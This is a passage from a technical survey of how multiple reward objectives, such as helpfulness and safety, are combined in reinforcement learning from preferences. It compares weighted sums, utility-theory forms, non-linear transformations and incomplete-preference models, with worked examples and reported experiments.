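*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to teachers who disagree. The agent first explores with an internal reward for reaching states unlike those it has visited, so that the early clips are varied. Each teacher has a fixed set of weights over the environment's hidden rewards, and a separate network learns from that teacher's answers alone. The questions use weights scattered around the teacher's own, which again helps to separate the parts. Each teacher's overall score then becomes one objective, and six policies train on different weighted sums of these scores. LEMUR never learns the weights between teachers from feedback. It outputs the set of policies, and each user picks one.

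Across four simulated control tasks, LEMUR's clearest gain over the method of Mu and colleagues was on a hopping robot, where it reached a hypervolume of 3.67 million against 2.27 million. The two methods were within one standard deviation of each other on the other three. On a running robot, LEMUR kept more than 90% of the oracle's return, counting a random policy's return as zero, even when one teacher weighted two rewards 90:10 and the other 10:90. Performance improved with more comparisons, but 260 per teacher were enough for adequate policies. A test with human feedback on the running robot used 200 comparisons from each of two teachers, all made by members of the research team.

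A single reward model trained on all the teachers' pooled answers made little progress on any task. This supports separate scoring, but the test exaggerates the difference because Adikari and colleagues credited each teacher with the best of LEMUR's six policies, while the pooled model had only one. When they replaced the weighted sum with a non-linear rule that gives more weight to the worst-off teacher, LEMUR did about as well on the running robot. Keeping the scores separate seems to matter more here than adding them.

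### Learning the weights when the parts are given

In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026), the designer first lists a task's objectives and keeps asking why each one matters, until "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time". The designer then chooses a measurement for each fundamental objective, such as trip duration in seconds. Many of these measurements overlap, so in the second stage the designer draws a graph of which ones cause which others and finds the minimum-weight set that accounts for all the measurements of interest. Network-flow algorithms solve this problem exactly in polynomial time.

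The third stage fits the weights. The method asks the person to compare imaginary pairs of outcomes, chosen so that each answer rules out roughly half of the remaining possible weights. With two objectives, let helpfulness have weight w and safety 1 − w. The first question might offer one more point of helpfulness in exchange for one less point of safety, and a yes means w is above 0.5. The next question could then offer one more point of helpfulness for three fewer points of safety, which tests whether w is above 0.75. After ten answers, the remaining interval is less than a thousandth of the original. For n objectives, the number of questions grows only slightly faster than n.

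This efficiency depends on error-free answers from someone who really adds the scores. Whichever answer the person gives to each question, some weights still fit all the answers, so the answers never conflict. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but it also means that the procedure cannot detect a mistake or a non-linear rule. Someone who multiplies the scores would trade helpfulness for safety one for one near (4, 4), but near (9, 1) would want nine points of helpfulness in return for giving up one point of safety. The fitted weights would therefore depend on which imaginary outcomes the designer used. Shi and Knox report no experiments, but they defend linearity by arguing that it is easy to compute and interpret, and that designers can put non-linear effects into the measurements themselves.

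Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, allow for noise and state a recovery guarantee. For d objectives, they claim that on the order of

d · log(1/δ) / ε²

comparisons recover the weights to within an error proportional to ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons. The steps in their printed proof actually give ε⁴ in the denominator, although ε² is the usual rate for logistic regression under similar conditions.

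Cherukuri and Lala's algorithm takes the reward vector and the environment's dynamics as inputs, although they present the task as recovering a hidden vector of rewards. It calculates each policy's return on every objective and uses logistic regression to find the weights. Their guarantee also assumes that people prefer policies by a weighted sum, with Bradley–Terry noise, and that the compared options differ in every dimension. It therefore covers how many comparisons are needed to find the weights of a known linear rule, but not whether the rule is linear or what the component rewards are. Cherukuri and Lala list non-linear and strict-priority preferences among their limitations.

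Their main experiment used a simulated thermostat that balances energy efficiency against comfort. The true weights were 0.3 and 0.7, and the method recovered 0.232 and 0.768 on average. The recovered weights make a point of comfort worth 3.3 points of efficiency, compared with 2.3 under the true weights. Plain logistic regression recovered the weights almost as well, with a total error of 0.139 against 0.136 for their method. The main benefit of their method was that it produced a range of policies instead of one.

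### Why the best policy usually has supporting weights

The best technical defence of weighted sums allows people to combine objectives non-linearly. Suppose they apply a non-linear rule f to average returns, for example by multiplying average helpfulness by average safety. A policy that randomly picks one of two other policies to follow at the start of each run has average returns on the line segment between theirs. If such policies are allowed, the set K of achievable averages is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

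Let v* be the point in K where f is highest and v any other point in K. Every point on the line from v* to v is achievable, so f cannot rise as we leave v*. If f is smooth, its initial rate of change along that line is ∇f(v*) · (v − v*), where the gradient ∇f lists how fast f rises with each objective. This rate cannot be positive, so

∇f(v*) · v ≤ ∇f(v*) · v* for every v in K.

The best point under f therefore also maximises a weighted sum whose weights are the gradient of f at that point. These weights are non-negative if f is increasing. If f is also concave, any point that maximises the weighted sum given by the gradient of f at that point is a best point under f. This argument covers the product because the geometric mean is concave and ranks averages in the same order as the product. The minimum has no gradient where two objectives tie, but its best point still maximises a weighted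 sum for some set of weights.

A developer can therefore train policies for many weightings and let users pick among the results without writing down f. This is a good reason to use weighted sums as a search tool. But the argument fails when people combine objectives within each response and average afterwards, as the standard target for language models does. Suppose the possible responses score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Someone who multiplies the two scores within each response wants (4, 4) every time, since its product is 16 and the others' are 0. No weights select it, just as none selected the mining company's mixed site.

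### The right weights depend on the environment

Supporting weights exist for each environment, but they can differ between environments. Let x and y be non-negative average returns, and let the true value be xy. In the first environment, the agent can achieve any x and y with x² + y² at most 50. The best point is (5, 5), worth 25, and it also maximizes the equally weighted sum. In the second environment, the limit is x + 4y at most 20. The best point is (10, 2.5), also worth 25, but its sum is only 12.5. With equal weights, the agent would choose (20, 0), which has the largest sum, 20, but is worth 0.

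The gradient of xy is (y, x), which gives weights in the ratio 1:1 at (5, 5) and 1:4 at (10, 2.5).

| Weights on x and y | Choice where x² + y² ≤ 50 | Choice where x + 4y ≤ 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | (5, 5), worth 25 | (20, 0), worth 0 |
| 1:4 | about (1.7, 6.9), worth 11.8 | a tie along the whole edge from (20, 0) to (0, 5), worth between 0 and 25 |

Even the correct weights don't determine which point to choose in the second environment, because every point on the edge has the same weighted sum. Weights of 1:3.9 lead to (20, 0) and weights of 1:4.1 lead to (0, 5), both worth 0. A small error in the fitted weights can therefore lead to as bad a choice as a large one.

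Comparisons from the first environment might not reveal the problem, because near (5, 5) the product is almost the same as 5x + 5y − 25. At (6, 6), the product is 36 and the linear expression is 35. Weighted sums often predict people's judgements well, and here equal weights would fit almost perfectly but lead to a worthless policy in another environment. The developer could ask people again in each new environment and refit the weights, but the weights would then be local exchange rates that depend on what the agent can currently achieve. They would lose the stability across states and policies that made Harsanyi's weights attractive.

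Supporting weights may not exist if the agent has to use a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. Wang gives an example with three actions that score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6). Equal weights select the third. If the third scored (0.4, 0.4) instead, it would still be on the Pareto front, but under any weighting at least one of the other two would beat it. A coin flip between the first two averages (0.5, 0.5), so someone who cares only about averages and accepts randomisation loses nothing by giving up the third. A hospital that must treat identical patients identically can't randomise this way.

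A developer who scores objectives separately can still find such compromises by not adding the scores. Mu and colleagues prove that asking a teacher about one objective at a time is enough to recover the whole Pareto front, whatever its shape, because the answers show which policies dominate which. But the agent they train maximises weighted sums, so it is not trained to choose (0.4, 0.4). LEMUR aims only for policies that are best under some set of weights, which excludes such compromises from the start.

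## The view that a high score must not make up for a very low one

A weighted sum trades one objective against another at a fixed rate, so enough helpfulness can always make up for a loss of safety. People who reject this want a reward under which a dangerous answer scores low however helpful it is. Most of them still score the objectives separately and want to combine the scores into one number.

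A combination rule can limit compensation through curvature or interaction. Curvature means that further gains on an already high score add less and less to the combined score, leaving little to offset a failure on another objective. Interaction means that the value of one objective depends on the level of another, as when we multiply the scores.

### Keeney and Raiffa's two forms

In the 1970s, the decision theorists Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out a method for building one von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function from a separate function for each objective. Ha and Haddawy (1997) restate its main results in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*. The central condition is utility independence. An objective is utility independent of the others if a person ranks gambles on it the same way no matter what levels the others are fixed at. If helpfulness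 is utility independent of safety, someone who prefers a guaranteed helpfulness score of 5 to a coin flip between 0 and 10 when safety is 3 must also prefer it when safety is 9. The person may still care much more about helpfulness at one safety level than at another.

The worst-case rule fails this condition. With safety at 4, a guaranteed helpfulness of 4 is worth 4, while a coin flip between helpfulness of 0 and 10 is worth 2 on average, because the lower of the safety and helpfulness scores is either 0 or 4. With safety at 10, the guaranteed option is still worth 4 but the coin flip is worth 5 on average, so raising safety reverses the preference between the two helpfulness options.

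When the condition holds in both directions, it almost determines the combination rule. Let u₁ be the utility of helpfulness h and u₂ the utility of safety s, each running from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best. At any fixed level of safety, the overall utility u must rank gambles on helpfulness as u₁ does. Two utility functions that rank gambles alike can differ only in their zero point and unit, so

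u(h, s) = a(s) + b(s) · u₁(h), with b(s) positive.

By the same argument, u must be a straight-line function of u₂ at any fixed helpfulness. Only a constant and the terms u₁, u₂ and u₁u₂ fit both requirements. If the worst possible response has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, the result is

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂.

Here k₁ is the utility of a response that is as helpful and as unsafe as possible, and k₂ is the utility of one that is as safe and as useless as possible. The last term, the interaction, vanishes if k₁ + k₂ = 1, which leaves a weighted sum. If the sum of k₁ and k₂ is less than 1, each objective is worth more when the other is high. If it is more than 1, the objectives are substitutes, like two backup systems when only one has to work.

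For more objectives, the theory needs mutual utility independence, which means that every group of objectives is utility independent of the rest. The utility function must then take either the additive form

u = k₁u₁ + … + kₙuₙ

or the multiplicative form

1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁) · … · (1 + kkₙuₙ),

where k is a non-zero number that follows from k₁, …, kₙ. Ten objectives therefore need ten constants. If only each single objective is utility independent, the function needs a constant for every combination of objectives, which makes 1,023 for ten.

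The constants come from questions about gambles. If a person finds a perfectly helpful but completely unsafe response exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best possible response and a 90% chance of the worst, k₁ is 0.1. If the matching figure for a perfectly safe but useless response is 30%, k₂ is 0.3 and the interaction gets the remaining weight of 0.6. If each utility is the score divided by ten, the earlier responses A = (9, 1), B = (4, 4) and C = (6, 3) are worth 0.174, 0.256 and 0.258.

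C has a slightly higher value than the other two, but a flat refusal that scores (0, 9) is worth 0.27, more than any of the three. So an interaction does not by itself prevent compensation. Here, high safety makes up for zero helpfulness because k₂ is well above zero. The formula becomes the plain product only when k₁ and k₂ both shrink to zero, and a zero on either objective then makes the total value zero. The plain product is a limiting case of the theory, because someone who multiplies is indifferent to safety once helpfulness is zero, and so no longer ranks gambles on safety in the usual way.

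When objectives interact, this also changes what a developer can conclude from average scores. Ha and Haddawy compare two plans under the product rule. Plan 1 gives (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) half the time. Plan 2 gives each of those a quarter of the time and (1/3, 1/3) the other half of the time. Plan 1 has the higher average on both objectives, 1/2 against 5/12, but its average product is 0 and Plan 2's is 1/18. Ha and Haddawy prove that such reversals cannot happen if utility is additive, or if the objectives vary independently of each other under each plan. A developer who values helpfulness and safety in the same response, but reports only the average of each, could therefore choose the wrong model.

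### Adding log-probabilities

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) limited how much a high score can make up for a low one by applying a non-linear function to each score before adding them. They first defined a response as good on an objective if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference response. The trained model should then behave like the starting model, but be more likely to give good responses.

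Their formula follows in three steps:

1. When training includes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model π_ref, the ideal policy gives each response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(u(x, y)/τ), where u is the reward and τ is the weight of the penalty.
2. To multiply each response's original probability by its chance of being good, with τ = 1, the reward must be the logarithm of that chance.
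3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of beating the reference is σ(r − r_ref), where r and r_ref are the scores of the response and the reference.

The reward for one objective is therefore log σ(r − r_ref). For several objectives, Wang and colleagues add these terms:

u = log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + … + log σ(rₙ − rₙ,ref).

If the judgements on different objectives are independent for a given response, u is the log-probability that the response is good on all of them, so the sum works as a logical AND.

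Take a response that beats its helpfulness reference by 4 points but falls short of its safety reference by 4, and another that equals both references. The score gaps are (4, −4) and (0, 0), and a plain sum gives both responses 0. The transformed scores are

log σ(4) + log σ(−4) = −0.02 − 4.02 = −4.04

log σ(0) + log σ(0) = −0.69 − 0.69 = −1.39 after rounding.

These correspond to a 1.8% and a 25% chance of being good on both objectives. If the starting model gives the two responses equally often and τ is 1, the ideal trained model gives the balanced response about 14 times as often as the other one.

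The transformed score rises almost linearly with the raw score below the reference, then flattens above it, approaching zero without reaching it. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two very good responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. Training on raw scores raises the odds of the second relative to the first tenfold, although a person would hardly notice the difference between them. Training on transformed scores raises those odds by about 1%. The transformation also reduces how much the policy gains from exploiting errors in the reward model at very high scores.

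The independence assumption matters because separate reward models cannot capture how judgements on different objectives are correlated. If a response has a 50% chance of being good on each of two objectives, its chance of being good on both could be anything from 0 to 50%, but the formula always gives 25%.

In Keeney and Raiffa's terms, this reward is additive, with no interaction between objectives. A coin flip between (4, −4) and (−4, 4) has the same average transformed score, −4.04, as a coin flip between (4, 4) and (−4, −4). Yet the average chance that a response is good on both objectives is 1.8% for the first and 48% for the second. The score of a single response represents a logical AND of the objectives, but averaging scores across responses does not give the average chance of success.

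Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model. They fitted one reward model to human comparisons of helpfulness and another to comparisons of harmlessness, both from data released by Anthropic. Their baseline was the best of nine weighted sums of the raw scores. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both objectives. The transformed sum produced more wins than the baseline at every distance from the starting model.

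The transformation also won when the researchers did no further training and picked the highest-scoring of up to 191 responses. This helps isolate the transformation's effect, because picking among the starting model's own responses leaves less room to exploit reward errors than training does. However, a response counted as a success only if it met the criterion for every objective. The experiment therefore shows that the transformation produces balanced responses, but not whether people would prefer them overall.

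The choice of reference matters a great deal. For harmlessness alone, the researchers used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness alone, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. When they replaced this estimate with a constant zero, the log-sigmoid reward did worse than the raw reward, partly because Bradley–Terry scores have no meaningful zero point. In the combined reward, the references also act as weights. A lower reference for helpfulness makes its score flatten sooner, which shifts the policy towards harmlessness.

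### Steeper penalties for low scores

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, took their curve from economics. The Inada conditions describe how satisfaction depends on the amount of a good such as bread. More bread is always better, but each extra loaf adds less, the benefit of another loaf tends to zero as the supply grows, and the benefit of the first crumb is unlimited. The researchers transform a score r as follows:

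T(r) = ((r − t + 1)^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ) if r is above t

T(r) = β(r − t) if r is at or below t.

The threshold t marks a satisfactory score, γ sets how quickly gains above t lose value, and β sets the penalty for each point below t. When γ = 1, the part above the threshold becomes ln(r − t + 1). The function only loosely follows the Inada conditions, because its slope is β at every score below the threshold.

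The main experiment used Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, and the same Anthropic data. The researchers transformed only the harmlessness score and added the raw helpfulness score. They searched a small set of values and chose t = 0, γ = 1 and β = 2. A larger language model then compared the results with those of a model whose reward was the plain sum of the two scores.

Excluding ties, the transformed reward won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons. Since 55% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, it won about a third of all harmlessness comparisons and lost about a ninth. Maura-Rivero and colleagues' 2026 workshop version reports the same figures. However, the baseline was weak. It often produced irrelevant medical disclaimers and smiley faces, and the researchers did not tune its weights. Below the threshold, β = 2 doubles the weight on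 harmlessness, so a weighted sum with that weight might have achieved part of the gain.

Two variants show how much depends on the settings:

| Harmlessness transformation | Harmlessness win rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Double penalty below zero, logarithm above | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Double penalty below zero, straight line above | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| No extra penalty below zero, logarithm above | 0.88 | 0.07 |

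These rates exclude ties, which made up 82% of the harmlessness comparisons in the last row. The variant in that row became evasive and lost nearly every decided comparison on helpfulness. In theory, the opposite should have happened, because the logarithm reduces the reward for extra harmlessness and should leave more room for helpfulness. The variant with two straight lines did about as well overall as the chosen one, so the logarithm seems to have contributed little. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge some sensitivity to these settings. Their best threshold was also zero for every prompt, the kind of fixed reference that hurt Wang and colleagues' method, though the two teams used different curves and transformed different scores.

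Another family of rules, called soft maximin, makes low scores count for much more without ignoring the others, as the worst-case rule does. One version transforms each score x and adds the results, using

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise.

A score of −1 costs 1.7 points and a score of −4 costs 53.6. If we use the exponential part for positive scores too, the sum ranks outcomes exactly as the soft minimum does:

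softmin(x) = −log(e^(−x₁) + … + e^(−xₙ)).

When one score is far below the rest, the soft minimum is almost equal to that score.

In small grid worlds, agents had to finish a task without side effects such as dropping bottles. Agents with the split function often made fewer serious mistakes while learning than agents with a threshold rule, and the difference was clearest when dropped bottles broke. After learning, both kinds of agent did equally well in three of the four worlds. The threshold rule did better in the fourth, where the agent had to push a box out of its way. In another test, agents gathered food, drink and gold. An agent that used the exponential for both positive and negative scores mostly ignored gold, even when it became very plentiful. One that used the logarithm for positive scores gathered much more gold and slightly less food and drink.

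These rules differ in how far a high score on one objective can make up for a low score on another. We can compare them using the earlier two responses, with gaps of (4, −4) and (0, 0), by asking how large the helpfulness gap would have to be to make up for −4 on safety.

| Rule | (4, −4) | (0, 0) | Helpfulness gap that offsets −4 on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Raw helpfulness plus Inada-inspired harmlessness | −4 | 0 | 8 |
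| Soft maximin, split function | −52 | 0 | about 2 × 10²³ |
| Sum of log-sigmoids | −4.04 | −1.39 | none is enough |
| Soft minimum | −4.00 | −0.69 | none is enough |

The Inada-inspired reward, in the form the researchers tested, only doubles the penalty for unsafety, so enough helpfulness can still offset it. The log-sigmoid and the soft minimum limit how much helpfulness can add to the reward, so it cannot make up for a large enough failure. The same limit applies when the low score is a mistake. If the safety model wrongly gives a harmless medical answer a gap of −4, no amount of helpfulness can make up for it.

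### Power means of average rewards

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, use a weighted version of the power mean,

(α₁z₁^p + … + αₘzₘ^p)^(1/p), with p at most 1,

where the weights α add up to 1 and p sets how strongly low scores count. At p = 0.5 with equal weights, A and B tie at 4 and C scores 4.37. Xiong and Singh first define the rule for single responses, but their algorithm applies it to each objective's average reward, less the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The developer sets a target c, and the algorithm looks for a policy whose averages come as close as possible to the region where the power mean is at least c.

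The practical version of the algorithm needs little training:

1. Train one model for each objective.
2. Blend the models' response probabilities according to a set of weights, which start out equal.
3. Estimate the blend's average reward on each objective from 100 examples.
4. Find the nearest point in the target region and shift the weights towards the objectives that fall short.
5. Repeat from step 2, seven rounds in all.

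The method solves an ordinary weighted-sum problem in each round. It uses the fact that the best averages under such a rule also maximise some weighted sum.

Xiong and Singh tested it on Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, using existing reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. They set p to 0.5 and tried five sets of weights for each of two pairs of objectives. They measured the distance between a policy's average rewards and the target region, so lower is better. With equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, their method's distance was 0.015, compared with 0.078 and 0.103 for two methods that use weighted sums. Their method had the shortest distance in nine of the ten settings. In the tenth, a weighted-sum method was slightly closer, at 0.572 compared with 0.578.

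Training directly on the non-linear reward ended further from the target than both weighted-sum methods in nine of the ten settings. Xiong and Singh suggest that the cause was their treatment of negative rewards, which they had to replace with zero before applying the power mean. A policy gets no signal for improving a score from −2 to −1 if both count as zero. The comparison was also uneven, because the direct method combined the scores within each response but the test combined the average scores. The result is therefore evidence that such rewards are difficult to optimise, but only weak evidence against non-linear rules.

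For the worst-case rule, Xiong and Singh compared their method with an existing one that maximises the lowest reward. On harmlessness and helpfulness, the lower of the two average rewards was 0.034 with their method and −0.135 with the existing one. On harmlessness and humour, the existing method did better, with 1.146 against 1.097, although Xiong and Singh describe their own results as better.

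Applying the rule to averages also weakens the protection it offers, because high safety for one user can then make up for no safety for another. A developer who wants every response to be acceptable has to apply the rule to each response.

### Direct comparisons of rules

The most direct test comes from drug design. Gao, Jeon and colleagues (*C-MORAL*, 2026) trained language models to modify a molecule so that its weak properties improve while its good ones stay within a narrow band. An attempt succeeded only if both happened. Software predicted the properties, which included toxicity and the ability to reach the brain.

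Gao and colleagues started from the same model each time, a version of Mistral 7B that could already do the task, and changed the reward. One training algorithm combined the property scores into a single reward and compared it across candidate molecules. The other first standardised each property's scores within a group of candidates, so that every property had the same spread, and then combined them. They also tried using a sigmoid to put the raw scores on a common scale from 0 to 1.

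| Reward used in training | Success rate | Similarity to the original molecule |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 33.7% | 0.58 |
| Arithmetic mean | 24.2% | 0.35 |
| Geometric mean | 39.7% | 0.58 |
| Geometric mean, sigmoid scores | 48.9% | 0.59 |
| Linear combination of standardised scores | 9.5% | 0.28 |
| Soft minimum of standardised scores | 37.3% | 0.57 |
| Soft minimum of standardised scores, with sigmoid | 47.0% | 0.59 |

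Training on either linear reward made the model worse, as it learned to improve the easy properties and sacrifice the rest. Differences in units could explain part of the gap between the arithmetic and geometric means, because a property with a wide range dominates an arithmetic mean, and Gao and colleagues did not report an arithmetic mean of the sigmoid scores. Units cannot explain the gap in the standardised comparison, where every property had the same spread and the soft minimum still succeeded about four times as often. The sigmoid added another nine or ten points under both algorithms, so the scale of the scores mattered as well as the rule for combining them.

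This is good evidence that a non-linear reward helps when every requirement has to be met. That was true in this task because a drug candidate that is toxic or doesn't reach its target is useless. Human preferences between helpfulness and safety may or may not have the same structure.

A similar problem arises in mathematical reasoning, where a process reward model scores each step of a solution and some rule must combine those scores into one. Suppose one solution has ten steps that each score 0.95, and another has nine steps that score 1 and one that scores 0.2. Their means are almost equal, at 0.95 and 0.92, but their minimums are far apart, at 0.95 and 0.2. The product is also higher for the first solution, at 0.60 against 0.2, but it falls as solutions get longer, even when no step is doubtful. Twenty steps at 0.95 have a product of only 0.36.

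Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, consider several rules for combining step scores, including the product and the minimum. They adopt the minimum because a single fatal error ruins a solution and valid steps cannot repair it. Their reward model, which reads the steps in both directions, picked correct solutions more often than models that read only forwards, with an average relative gain of 10.6% over 54 configurations. The argument for the minimum is logical, and the gain is evidence only for reading in both directions.

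### The objection that designers impose the rule

The researchers did not learn the form of the combination rule from people's choices in any of these experiments. Wang and colleagues chose the reference responses, Maura-Rivero and colleagues searched for settings that scored well with an automated judge, and Xiong and Singh fixed p in advance. Critics can object that this replaces the labellers' opinion about trade-offs with the designer's. A labeller who would accept a small risk for a much better answer cannot express that view by judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The objection is more serious when the researchers also measure success by balance, since a rule that favours balance will then tend to look better whether or not people want it.

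Wang and colleagues answer that developers cannot avoid making a choice. Any increasing transformation of a score preserves its ranking of responses, so the ranking alone doesn't determine which version of the score to maximise or how to combine it with other scores. They propose stating openly that the goal is to be good on every objective, and deriving the rule from that goal. This is a strong reply to developers who add raw scores by default, because adding is also an imposed rule, but a weaker one to supporters of a single learned score, who ask labellers for overall judgements and let the network infer the trade-off.

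A developer can also learn part of the rule. Xiong and Singh propose asking people to name the objective on which two responses differ most, as well as which response is better on it. They assume that the chance of naming objective i is proportional to

exp(αᵢ · |rᵢ(x, y₁) − rᵢ(x, y₂)|),

and estimate the weights α from the answers. If people often name safety even when the gap in safety is small, its weight must be high. This assumes that people name what matters to them, although they might simply name what is easiest to notice. Xiong and Singh leave learning p, which controls how far one score can make up for another, to future work. Maura-Rivero and colleagues likewise suggest learning the threshold, and combining their method with research on learning welfare functions from data.

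Keeney and Raiffa's approach gives a fuller answer because it finds the rule for combining objectives by questioning people. A developer would first check whether a person's ranking of gambles on helpfulness changes with the level of safety, and whether their ranking of gambles on safety changes with the level of helpfulness. If neither changes, two more questions determine k₁ and k₂, and therefore the size of the interaction. The answers could show that the person combines the objectives by adding them. However, the questions concern gambles between extreme responses, which few labellers have had to consider, and each objective needs a well-defined best and worst level.

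Imposing a rule is easier to defend for some objectives than for others. When an unsafe answer could hurt people outside the conversation, a designer has good reason to limit how much safety can be traded for helpfulness, even if the user or labeller would accept a larger trade. That reason doesn't apply to a trade-off between brevity and detail, where the people affected are often similar to those who make the comparisons.

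## The view that objectives should not be merged into one number

Every rule discussed so far either ranks two responses or treats them as exactly equal. Some researchers argue that a person can rationally decline to rank two responses with opposite strengths, and that a reward model should record this answer instead of forcing a choice.

People who hold this view give up von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness axiom but keep transitivity, independence and continuity. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom because he doubted it even as an ideal of rationality. He imagined someone who prefers a cup of cocoa to a gamble with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, but prefers the gamble if the chances are reversed. This person may be unwilling to name the exact odds that would make the cocoa and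 the gamble equally good, and Aumann saw nothing irrational in that.

Declining to rank two options is different from judging them equally good, and slightly improving one of the options can distinguish the two cases. Suppose a labeller won't rank A = (9, 1) against C = (6, 3), where the first number is helpfulness and the second is safety. If the labeller judged A and C equally good, they would prefer A once its helpfulness rose to 9.1. If they still decline to rank them, A and C are incomparable.

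### Several utilities at once

If no single utility function can represent such preferences, several can. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, gives conditions under which a vector of utilities represents an incomplete ranking. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, extend the idea to lotteries. They use a set U of utility functions and the following rule:

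p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U.

Here E_p(u) is the average of u under lottery p. When the utilities rank two lotteries in opposite orders, the lotteries are incomparable. If U contains only helpfulness and safety, C beats D = (5, 2) because C scores higher on both, but A and C are incomparable. Dubra and colleagues prove that independence and a slightly strengthened continuity condition guarantee that such a set exists for any finite list of outcomes, and for many infinite ones. They also argue that incomplete preferences arise naturally when the "person" is a group whose members have different aims.

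A person can give up completeness without having to add objectives together or judge each one only by its average. In the earlier choice between a coin flip over (10, 0) and (0, 10) and a guaranteed (4, 4), the coin flip has the higher average on both objectives, so it wins if U contains only helpfulness and safety. Someone who also cares about balance within each response could include the product of the two scores in U. The guaranteed response has the higher product, so the two options become incomparable.

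Dubra and colleagues also prove that two sets of utilities represent the same preferences only if they generate the same set once we include constants, non-negative weighted sums and limits of these. Adding helpfulness plus safety to U as a third utility does not change the preferences it represents, because the new utility is a weighted sum of the other two. For a finite list in which no utility equals a non-negative weighted sum of the others plus a constant, the preferences determine each utility apart from its zero point and unit. But this result assumes error-free answers about every pair of lotteries, which no annotator could give.

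### A Bradley–Terry model with four answers

Bianconi (2025), in *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, motivates the practical version of this view with self-driving cars. Passengers may struggle to put numbers on speed, safety and comfort, but can easily say that one journey was faster and another safer. Most reward-learning methods, including that of Christiano and colleagues, discard such answers.

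In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) keep the objectives separate. An annotator sees two trajectories and says whether the first is better than, worse than, equal to or incomparable with the second. The researchers assume that the annotator has one utility per objective and that the developer knows the number of objectives. They require "better" to be the most likely answer when the first trajectory is far ahead on every objective, and "worse" when it is far behind on every objective. "Equal" must be most likely when the two trajectories' utilities are nearly the same on every objective, and "incomparable" when the first is far ahead on some objectives and equally far behind on others.

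Their multi-objective Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a score:

- better: (δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2
- worse: −(δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2
- equal: α
- incomparable: γ · √d · std(δ) + β

The probability of an answer is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all four answers. The constants α and β set how readily the annotator says "equal" and "incomparable", and γ sets how sensitive the annotator is to conflict. With one objective and no "incomparable" answer, the model becomes an established extension of Bradley–Terry that allows ties. Removing ties as well gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

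The term std(δ) is the standard deviation of the differences, so √d · std(δ) is the distance from δ to the nearest point where all the differences are equal. If the first trajectory leads by 4 on both objectives, this spread is zero. If it leads by 4 on one and trails by 4 on the other, the spread is 5.66 and the differences add up to zero, so neither "better" nor "worse" gets a high score. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the model predicts these answers:

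| Differences (helpfulness, safety) | Better | Worse | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| (4, 4) | 94% | under 1% | 5% | 2% |
| (4, −4) | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% |
| (3, −2), as for A against C | 15% | 6% | 25% | 54% |
| (4, 0) | 51% | 1% | 19% | 29% |

In the last row, the first trajectory is more helpful and equally safe, so the objectives don't conflict, but the model still gives "incomparable" a 29% chance. This weakness arises because the spread measures how much the differences vary in size, whether or not they have opposite signs. If γ is too high, "incomparable" can become more likely than "better" even when one trajectory dominates the other. To avoid this and meet the original requirements, γ must be between 0 and 0.71 with two objectives and between 0.31 and 0.61 with three. With four or more, no value of γ satisfies both conditions.

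The model also contains a merged score. The odds of "better" against "worse" are e^(δ₁ + … + δ_d), so annotators who choose one of these answers behave as if they add the utilities. Even with the extra answers, the model doesn't fit an annotator who multiplies helpfulness by safety before choosing.

An annotator may also call two medical answers "incomparable" either because they lack the information to judge them or because they understand both and see a real conflict. Drago and colleagues model only the conflict. The constant β can account for a general reluctance to choose, but not for reluctance that varies with the question's difficulty.

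### Why training can get stuck

Fitting a weighted sum with ordinary Bradley–Terry avoids bad local optima because the loss (the negative log-probability of the observed answers) is a convex function of the utility differences. Drago and colleagues prove that no model that meets their requirements has a convex loss for all four answers when there are two or more objectives.

The proof uses pairs in which one objective improves by x and another gets worse by x. It assumes that every answer's loss is convex and derives a contradiction, using the fact that a convex function with finite limits at both ends of a line must be constant.

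1. "Incomparable" must be the most likely answer at both ends of the line, so its probability there is more than a quarter. Its loss therefore has finite limits at both ends, and its probability is a constant p.
2. At x = 0, "equal" must be more likely than "incomparable", so p is less than one half.
3. If the probability of "equal" approached a positive limit at either end, convexity would prevent it from exceeding that limit anywhere. The limit must be below p, but at x = 0 the probability of "equal" is above p. So its probability must fall to zero at both ends.
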